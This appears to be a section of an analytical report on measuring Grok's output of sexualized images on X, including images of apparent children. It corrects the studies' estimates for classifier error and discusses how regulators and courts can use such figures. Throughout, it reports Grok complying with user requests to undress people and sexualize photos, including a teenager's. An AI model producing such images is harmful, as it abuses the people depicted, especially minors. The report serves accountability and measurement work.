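Conger and colleagues call their estimate conservative. Their article links to Grounding DINO, an object detector, and to OpenAI's moderation model, so the 41 percent presumably depends on where the reporters set the cut-off, though people did review a selection of the results. A separate count gives the estimate some support. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over one day in early January. The New York Times figure works out at about 8,300 an hour and CCDH's at 11,400, so the three rates are close for a harm with no agreed definition.

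The January estimates were good enough to show whether Grok was posting hundreds of sexualized images a day or hundreds of thousands, because no plausible error in the judges would confuse the two. Somebody deciding whether X had an urgent problem needed to know that. When about half of the images are sexualized, a false positive rate of a few percent changes the estimate only slightly. The estimates also described a broad category that X soon chose to restrict, in a January 14 announcement that covered "revealing clothing such as bikinis". They are much weaker evidence of how many images were non-consensual, because none of the January studies measured consent.

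All four studies cover only what Grok posted publicly on X. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that Grok's official account claimed more than 5.5 billion images in 30 days. If that is right, the 4.6 million images CCDH sampled from were equivalent to less than a thousandth of that output. AI Forensics also looked at two thousand user conversations with Grok. The overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, and it was far more explicit than the public posts. Those conversations show what Grok would produce away from X, but they don't provide a rate for private use.

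### Reworking the 3 percent

Fontana and colleagues published enough detail to check their correction. The judge flagged 2,643 of 50,041 conversations, an apparent rate of 5.3 percent. One annotator reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526 of them. The judge's precision was about 58 percent, even though it wrongly flagged only about 2.3 percent of the non-cases. The confirmed cases give a corrected rate of 3.05 percent of all conversations.

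The lower figure of 2.94 percent leaves out 57 conversations in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture and so may have consented. The range from 2.94 to 3.05 percent reflects only that decision and isn't a confidence interval. Sampling error alone would give a wider range, about 2.9 to 3.2 percent for the higher figure, and even that is too narrow because the cases are clustered. Nine users accounted for 309 of the 1,526 cases, and without those 309 the rate would be about 2.4 percent.

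Reviewing the flags removes false positives but can't find cases the judge missed. To assess those, Fontana and colleagues rely on a validation sample of 200 conversations, in which the judge's recall (sensitivity) was 98.5 percent for detecting requests and 98.3 percent for detecting Grok's compliance. They conclude that missed cases are probably limited, but acknowledge that the judge likely missed some.

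But that sample contained 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations, while in the full data unflagged conversations outnumbered flagged ones by 18 to 1. A recall of 98.3 percent is consistent with 58 cases found and one missed. The figures in the next table are calculated on the assumption that the missed case was genuine, with each half of the sample weighted by its share of the full data.

| | Conversations | Labeled in validation | Each one represents | Cases in validation | Cases in full data |
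|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 2,643 | 100 | 26 | about 58 | 1,526 (confirmed) |
| Unflagged | 47,398 | 100 | 474 | 1 | about 474 |

The total rises to about 2,000 cases, or 4.0 percent of conversations, and the judge's recall in the full data falls to about 76 percent. A single conversation in the validation sample moves the estimate by almost a percentage point, yet it is very weak evidence of the exact number. The 95 percent interval for one case in 100 runs from 0.03 to 5.4 percent, which puts the overall rate between 3.1 and 8.2 percent. Even if the validation had found no missed cases, the upper limit on the overall rate, using the rule of three, would still have been nearly 6 percent.

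Labeling another 1,000 unflagged conversations would narrow the interval a lot. If 1 percent of them were cases, it would be roughly 3.4 to 4.6 percent. Fontana and colleagues used a single annotator for the flagged conversations to limit people's exposure to disturbing material. That is a good reason not to repeat that review, but it applies much less to the unflagged conversations, since perhaps 99 in 100 of them contain no such material.

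Other errors could raise or lower the figure. Three of the researchers independently labeled the validation sample and agreed substantially but not fully (kappa was about 0.73). They differed over whether a picture was intimate, whether it showed a real person and whether the edit had made it more explicit. A stricter or more lenient annotator would have confirmed a different number of flags. The analysis also excluded 1,436 conversations whose images were no longer available, perhaps because X or the users had deleted them. Leaving aside any cases the judge missed, the rate would be 3.0 percent if none of those conversations were cases and 5.8 percent if all of them were.

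Even a rate of 8 percent would be far below the January figures, so missed cases can't explain the gap. A fairer summary of the study is that the rate was at least 3 percent, and possibly twice that, under its own definition and among conversations whose images survived.

### The figures on children

CCDH's sample contained 101 sexualized images of children, which scales up to the estimate of 23,338 in the results table that The Decoder reproduces. The 95 percent sampling interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000. It doesn't account for labeling errors, which here are more likely to be missed children than adults counted as children. People checked every image the judge had put in this category and kept only those showing someone "clearly under the age of 18", so few obvious adults should remain. Nobody reports a similar search for children among the other 19,899 images. If one in every thousand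 of those was a sexualized image of a child that the judge missed, the estimate would rise by about 4,600.

The count would also miss 17-year-olds who could pass for 19. It excludes cartoons, mostly anime, which CCDH estimated separately at about 9,900 images. CCDH's examples include a schoolgirl's selfie and child actors, but its method couldn't separate edited pictures of real children from invented figures across the whole sample.

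Bouchaud's 2 percent is the share of images showing anyone who appeared "18 years old or younger", whatever they were wearing, so it isn't comparable to CCDH's 0.5 percent. It also includes 18-year-olds, who are legally adults. Bouchaud checked these roughly 400 images by hand and found 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal attire, some of them very young. That is 0.15 percent of the full sample, so treating the 2 percent as the rate of sexualized minors would overstate Bouchaud's own count about thirteenfold. The 0.15 percent is less than a third of CCDH's rate, but the studies cover different dates and CCDH also counted sexual poses, so the gap doesn't show that either figure is wrong.

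Later that month, AI Forensics described the same 2 percent as people "appearing under 18", which no longer included 18-year-olds. It did explain in a footnote that these people were not necessarily in minimal attire.

Neither group claimed to have counted crimes. Bouchaud's report says it doesn't "provide, attempt to provide, or purport to offer a legal assessment" of whether anyone broke the rules. According to The Independent, CCDH's researchers took steps to avoid viewing child sexual abuse material, which was sensible given the law on possessing it, but researchers can't count material they avoid. CCDH's definition also covers a picture of a child in a swimsuit, which doesn't necessarily show the sexually explicit conduct that US law requires.

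The 101 images are useful even without extrapolation. Each was a specific post that somebody had looked at, and *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* (Gilmour, 2026) reports that 29 of them were still public on January 15. X could have acted on those 29 without knowing whether the total was 19,000 or 28,000.

### How "appear to depict children" became CSAM

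CCDH originally said, in a news agency report that SpaceDaily carried on January 22, that Grok had made an estimated three million sexualized images, including 23,000 "that appear to depict children". The same day, CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, called Grok a machine for producing "sexual abuse material". He was talking about the whole episode and stripping women without their permission, but the phrase became associated with the estimates.

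Accounts of CCDH's findings, including one by researchers, soon dropped its qualifications. A day later, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, described all three million images as non-consensual, which CCDH had no way of knowing. (The OECD notes that such entries don't represent its official views.) Within about a week, The Daily Aus was reporting that CCDH had found child sexual abuse material "every 41 seconds", although CCDH had used that interval for sexualized images of children. Fontana and colleagues, who are careful about consent in their own data, write that CCDH estimated millions of sexualized images "of real people", but its count included any people Grok had invented.

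By December, the figure was being cited as a minimum. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that Grok generated and spread "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and links to CCDH. "At least" presents the middle of an interval as its lower end. The phrase would be defensible if it referred only to children the judge had missed, but sampling error alone means the total could be 19,000. The change from "sexualized" to "CSAM" is more serious because it replaces a category that includes swimwear with a legal one that nobody had tested the images against.

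Vergnolle argues that if regulators can't act where "the content's illegality is least in doubt", they will hardly manage in harder cases. Some of the images may well have been plainly illegal. Bouchaud documented a sexually explicit edit of a teenager's photograph, made at a user's request. But the evidence of illegality comes from individual images, and how many of the 23,000 resemble them is unknown. CCDH's data support an estimate of 19,000 to 28,000 photorealistic sexualized images of people who looked clearly under 18, under a definition of "sexualized" that includes swimwear.

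## What can regulators and courts conclude from such numbers?

The estimate that Grok made about 23,000 sexualized images of children is enough to justify an official inquiry. But it is a weak basis for calculating a fine, and it can't establish that any particular image was illegal. The table lists five ways officials might use a harm figure, starting with the least demanding.

| Decision | What the evidence has to establish | Which error matters more |
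|---|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry | Some cases probably exist | Missed cases |
| Assessing systemic risk | A rate, its scale and its severity | Missed cases |
| Checking a commitment | A rate or delay, measured the same way each time | A change in the error rates between reports |
| Setting a penalty | A count, or how long the problem lasted | False flags |
| Proving a violation | One item | False flags |

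### Opening an inquiry

Ignoring a real problem usually does more harm than opening an inquiry that finds nothing, so a regulator can open one on the basis of a few documented cases. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, began investigating X on January 12, 2026, after "widespread reports" that people were using Grok to make and share potentially illegal images. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), refers to those reports and to evidence Ofcom gathered with its formal powers, but cites none of the outside estimates. The two best-known estimates can't have prompted the case, because CCDH and The New York Times published them ten days later.

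The European Commission opened its own case on January 26 to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026) quotes the Commission's statement that these risks "seem to have materialised". For that to be true, harmful images must have reached people in the EU, but it doesn't matter whether 3 or 65 percent of Grok's images were sexualized. In early December, Vergnolle still described the outcome as undecided.

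The US House of Representatives' document repository contains the press article by Conger and colleagues that reports both estimates, apparently as supporting material for a Judiciary Committee meeting on February 4, 2026. This doesn't mean that the committee checked the numbers. The article gives no error rates for either estimate, so legislators can't use the record to correct them for classification errors.

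Campaigners can also submit individual posts. For a complaint about X, Good Law Project (2026), a British legal campaign group, had counterterrorism experts identify posts that appeared to break the law and explain their context. Regulators can use such a collection to see how X responds to reports of illegal posts, but not to estimate how common those posts are, because the experts chose which ones to include. PoliticsHome reports that Ofcom asked campaign groups and members of Parliament for cases in which platforms had left illegal content online after complaints or made it hard to report.

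### Assessing systemic risk

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) identifies these articles as the basis of the Commission's case. The assessment has to consider how severe and how probable a harm is, so a low percentage alone doesn't make a risk small. For example, if 0.01 percent of 4.6 million images were illegal, there would be 460 illegal images.

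Missed cases are the more serious error here, because a platform that underestimates a risk may not build the safeguards it needs. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports under the DSA assessed Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". An outside estimate with a wide margin of error can still be good evidence against such a rating.

The same estimate doesn't show whether the company broke the law. According to PoliticsHome, Ofcom has stressed that the UK's Online Safety Act requires effective measures, not the complete elimination of illegal content. A regulator therefore has to consider the rate alongside what the company knew and what safeguards were available.

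### What companies must disclose about accuracy

Regulators could check such figures more easily if companies published their classifiers' error rates, and EU law partly requires this. Article 15 of the DSA requires online services to report each year on their use of automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Small companies are generally exempt. Under Article 42, very large platforms report every six months and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. The Commission adopted standard templates for these reports, and the first reports using them were due in early 2026.

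Article 15 doesn't prescribe a measure of accuracy. Suppose a platform automatically removes 10,000 posts, users appeal 500 of the removals and the platform reverses 100. It could report an error rate of 1 percent of removals or 20 percent of appeals. Neither figure counts wrongful removals that nobody appealed, or illegal posts that the system missed. To estimate the missed posts, the platform would have to label a random sample of what it left online. The reported figures also describe the platform's own moderation tools, so an outside group that used a different classifier can't use them to correct its count.

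The Online Safety Act regulates a detection tool's accuracy before it goes into use. Ofcom (2025) explains that it can issue a Technology Notice requiring a service to deal with terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse content. If the notice requires detection technology, that technology must be accredited as meeting minimum accuracy standards that the Secretary of State approves and publishes on Ofcom's advice. Ofcom must also consider how prevalent the content is on the service before it issues a notice, so a harm rate is directly relevant to its decision.

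Even an accredited tool can give a poor estimate of how common illegal content is, because such content can be so rare that false flags outnumber true cases. The tool could still be useful if people reviewed its flags before the service removed anything.

In the United States, NIST's guidance on automated evaluations is voluntary, and the 2026 draft concerned benchmark testing in general. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a company advertises accuracy that it can't support. In 2025, it took action against Workado, which claimed that the AI-text detector it sold was 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that it was 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text. The detector's model had been trained only on academic writing, so using it on other text is an example of distribution shift. The settlement barred Workado from making such claims without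 competent and reliable evidence.

In December 2024, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for its claim that its facial recognition software was free of gender and racial bias. Cases like this concern what companies tell customers. They create no general duty to publish a classifier's error rates, and a campaign group's research report isn't normally an advertisement for a classifier.

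### Checking a company's commitments

A company's promise is easier to check if it concerns something that doesn't need to be classified, such as review time. In May 2026, X promised to review UK reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorism content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85 percent of them within 48 hours. Ofcom (2026) accepted the commitments and arranged to receive performance data every quarter for a year. The targets cover only reports made through X's dedicated UK tool for illegal content.

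Both targets measure speed, and they allow long delays. If X reviews 85 percent of reports in one hour, the other 15 percent can take an average of 154 hours (more than six days) without pushing the overall average above 24 hours.

They also don't measure whether X makes the right decisions. Suppose users report 1,000 posts, of which 300 are illegal. If X reviews all 1,000 within an hour but leaves 200 of the illegal posts online, it still meets both targets.

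X's first quarterly report had a similar gap. In October, Ofcom said that X had met the agreed review times but that Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X removed illegal hate and terrorism content (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). Ofcom plans to check X's data with its own tests, according to Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X*. To show whether X's decisions are right, those tests would need a sample of reported posts, including posts X left online, that lawyers have labeled independently.

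Public accounts have confused reviewing a post with removing it. Good Law Project's *Ofcom to take action against X over illegal posts, following our complaint* (2026) describes X's commitment as a duty to remove at least 85 percent of reported posts within 48 hours. If fewer than 85 percent of the reports were justified, X could meet that target only by removing lawful posts.

The group itself told Ofcom that X had taken down 3.3 percent of posts and accounts belonging to designated terrorist organizations and known terrorists, and had moderated 4 percent of posts encouraging extreme violence. Labeling errors are unlikely to overturn the finding that X acted on few of them. Even if half of the violent posts were lawful and every post X acted on was illegal, X would have acted on only 8 percent of the illegal ones. That figure applies to the posts the group selected, and X may treat other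 reports differently.

### Why an F1 of 0.85 can't correct a count

Ofcom said in May that it had reviewed evidence from several organizations, including the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). Ofcom's website hosts a CCDH report on antisemitism, apparently one of the documents Ofcom released in July after a freedom of information request. For the report, CCDH had GPT-4o label 1,147,914 English-language posts on X from February 2024 to January 2025. The model put 679,584 of them, or 59 percent, into one of six antisemitic categories. CCDH describes the labeling as 85 percent accurate, citing an F1 of 0.85, and warns that some of the 679,584 posts aren't antisemitic.

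That F1 score isn't enough to correct the count, or even to tell whether it is too high or too low, because it doesn't determine the judge's precision or sensitivity. If the judge missed nothing, its precision would be 74 percent and the true count about 502,000. If it made no false flags, its sensitivity would be 74 percent and the true count about 919,000.

A further problem with CCDH's figure is that it averages over seven labels, the six antisemitic categories and "Other". When the model confused a conspiracy theory with a character attack, its F1 fell, but the count of antisemitic posts did not change.

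CCDH published more than the F1. Two researchers independently checked each of 5,000 posts, and a team of three discussed any disagreements. The model had flagged a post that belonged in "Other" in 4.96 percent of the sample, and had put an antisemitic post in "Other" in 3.76 percent. The sample contained 695 posts that the model had labeled "Other". Together, these figures are enough to rebuild the comparison between the model's labels and the researchers' labels.

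| | All posts | Posts checked | Antisemitic according to the researchers | Estimated antisemitic posts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 679,584 | 4,305 | 4,057 (94%) | 640,000 |
| Not flagged | 468,330 | 695 | 188 (27%) | 127,000 |
| Total | 1,147,914 | 5,000 | 4,245 | 767,000 |

Missed posts outnumber false flags by about three to one, so CCDH's count is probably too low by its own definition, despite the warning about false flags. The estimate depends somewhat on how the false flags were spread over the six categories, because the check included a larger share of posts from the rare categories. Given the published precision figures, the total is between about 765,000 and 794,000, before a sampling margin of roughly ±16,000.

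Correcting the count with the judge's sensitivity and specificity in the sample could still give a badly wrong estimate. The sample sensitivity is 95.6 percent and the false positive rate is 32.8 percent. Putting those figures into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives about 482,000 posts. This estimate is wrong because CCDH chose similar numbers of posts from each of the model's seven labels. Unflagged posts make up 14 percent of the sample but 41 percent of the full data, so the sample underrepresents both missed cases and correctly unflagged posts. Weighting the flagged and unflagged posts separately, as in the table, avoids the problem.

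The corrected figure still isn't a count of illegal posts, because CCDH's categories describe content likely to violate X's policies, and the posts came from users in six countries or with no stated location. About 43,500 were labeled Holocaust denial or distortion, which isn't in itself an offense in Britain. The 59 percent also isn't the rate of antisemitism on X, because CCDH had searched for posts containing keywords, such as terms for Jewish people combined with words like "control" or "evil".

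A second report on Ofcom's website, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fuelling Hate*, gives an accuracy figure better suited to its purpose. An AI system flagged 4,379 replies on X as promoting violence against Muslims or migrants, and tests found that 95 percent of its flags were correct, so about 4,160 of the replies should be real cases. Apart from sampling error in the 95 percent, this precision figure is enough to support a claim that there were at least roughly that many violent replies, but it can't show how many the system missed.

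### Setting a penalty

False flags become the more serious error once a number can increase a punishment. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Before making a final decision, it has to issue a provisional notice with its evidence and let the company respond. Fines under the DSA can reach 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, and the Commission has to consider the nature, gravity, duration and recurrence of the violation when setting them.

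Neither law imposes a fixed amount per illegal image, so an estimated count can at most help show how serious the violation was. A cautious regulator would use the lower end of the interval. It would also need evidence that the counted images meet the legal definition, which the Grok estimates don't provide.

The count matters more under a law that sets a penalty for each violation. In Fontana and colleagues' study of Grok, the annotator rejected 1,117 of the classifier's 2,643 flags. Fining the company for every flag would punish it for those 1,117 conversations too. A fair penalty would count only the flags that people have confirmed, even though this leaves out any violations the classifier missed.

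### Proving a violation in court

A system's harm rate provides almost no evidence about whether a particular image is illegal. The rate is more relevant when a plaintiff argues that a company released a product with inadequate safeguards, because that dispute is about how the product generally behaves.

In US federal courts, an expert who presents such a rate has to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors that trial judges can consider:

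- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

The list is flexible, and no particular error rate makes evidence admissible. For a language-model judge, an expert should be able to give the error rates on outputs like those in the case. An accuracy figure from a public benchmark would be easy to challenge if the model judge made different mistakes on the defendant's system. The expert also has to explain which definition the model judge applied, because a well-validated measure of sexualized images may still be irrelevant to a claim about images made without consent. NIST's guidance is voluntary but might help with the factor on standards.

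A lawyer might try to avoid these questions by presenting a model's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to such machine-generated evidence if the same evidence would have to meet them when an expert presented it. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Under the normal rulemaking timetable, it can't take effect before December 2027. Rule 702 already applies when an expert relies on a model's labels, so the proposal matters mainly when a lawyer introduces output through someone who can't explain how the model works.

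### Who should have to validate the numbers?

Researchers outside a company can't always validate a harm rate, because the company may hold the only complete data. CCDH's collection tool returned at most 280 characters of each post and gave no view counts for 63 percent of them. Collecting data also carries legal risk. Conger and colleagues report that Elon Musk sued CCDH in 2023 for collecting data from X for research on hate speech. A court dismissed the suit, but an appeal was pending in January 2026. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers the access to public data that the DSA requires.

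If regulators ignored every estimate without validated error rates, a company could protect itself by withholding data. Regulators would also struggle to start an investigation, because they may only be able to obtain a reliable estimate by investigating. Sir Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, told members of Parliament that before the investigation, "we did not know" what Grok had actually done with nudification (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026).

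The case for strict validation is also strong. A campaign group can raise the measured rate by choosing a broad definition, difficult prompts or a low cut-off, and a company can lower it by making the opposite choices. Companies can also check their judges on easy examples and publish impressive accuracy figures. Official secrecy can make it hard to see whether anyone has caught such choices. The person who asked for Ofcom's evidence pointed out that some of the organizations might be partisan. Ofcom's reply, *Freedom of Information request* (2026), released some of the material but withheld Ofcom's assessments, so the public can't tell how much weight Ofcom gave to CCDH's count.

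Estimates should need stronger validation when the decision has more serious consequences, and whoever controls the data should supply what the validation requires. An unvalidated estimate with a clear method can justify an inquiry. The regulator can then order the company to provide a random sample of outputs, have independent people label the sample, and base any penalty decision on the result. A company that refuses to provide the sample shouldn't benefit from the resulting uncertainty.

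Outside groups can still do a lot without a platform's help. CCDH's 5,000 labels were enough to correct its count of antisemitic posts, and checking them didn't require X's cooperation. Asking groups to publish the full comparison between human and automatic labels is therefore a modest demand, except where the law prevents them from keeping the content.

Regulators can also collect their own data. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom announced tests of X and Grok for February and March 2026, using accounts and devices it controlled. Because the testers choose the requests, the results don't give a rate for ordinary use. Ofcom has determined that xAI, which develops Grok, is outside its jurisdiction in this case. It may therefore learn little from its investigation of X about what people do with Grok outside X.

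### What a usable report has to state

A regulator or court can't correct a harm rate, or decide what it is good for, without the following facts:

1. **Definition:** the exact category the judge applied, and any legal elements that nobody checked.
2. **Source of the outputs:** whether they came from test prompts or real use, how the evaluator sampled them, and how many were excluded or unavailable. The dates and the location of the test accounts matter too. Punto Informatico reports that X has blocked pornographic content in the Grok app for users with UK internet addresses, so the same test could give different results in London and Paris.
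3. **Unit:** whether the figure counts images, posts, conversations or users, and the total number of each.
4. **Judge:** the model version, its instructions and cut-off, and whether it saw the user's request or only the output.
5. **Audit sample:** how the evaluator chose it, who labeled it, how often they disagreed and how many items they couldn't decide.
6. **Errors:** the number of true cases and non-cases among both flagged and unflagged items in the audit sample, for each system or group in a comparison. The report also needs the numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs in the full data.
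7. **Result:** the apparent rate, the corrected rate and an interval that allows for the judge's errors, sampling error and any clustering by user or prompt.
8. **Confirmed cases:** how many individual items people have checked and confirmed, separately from any total that the evaluator has extrapolated.
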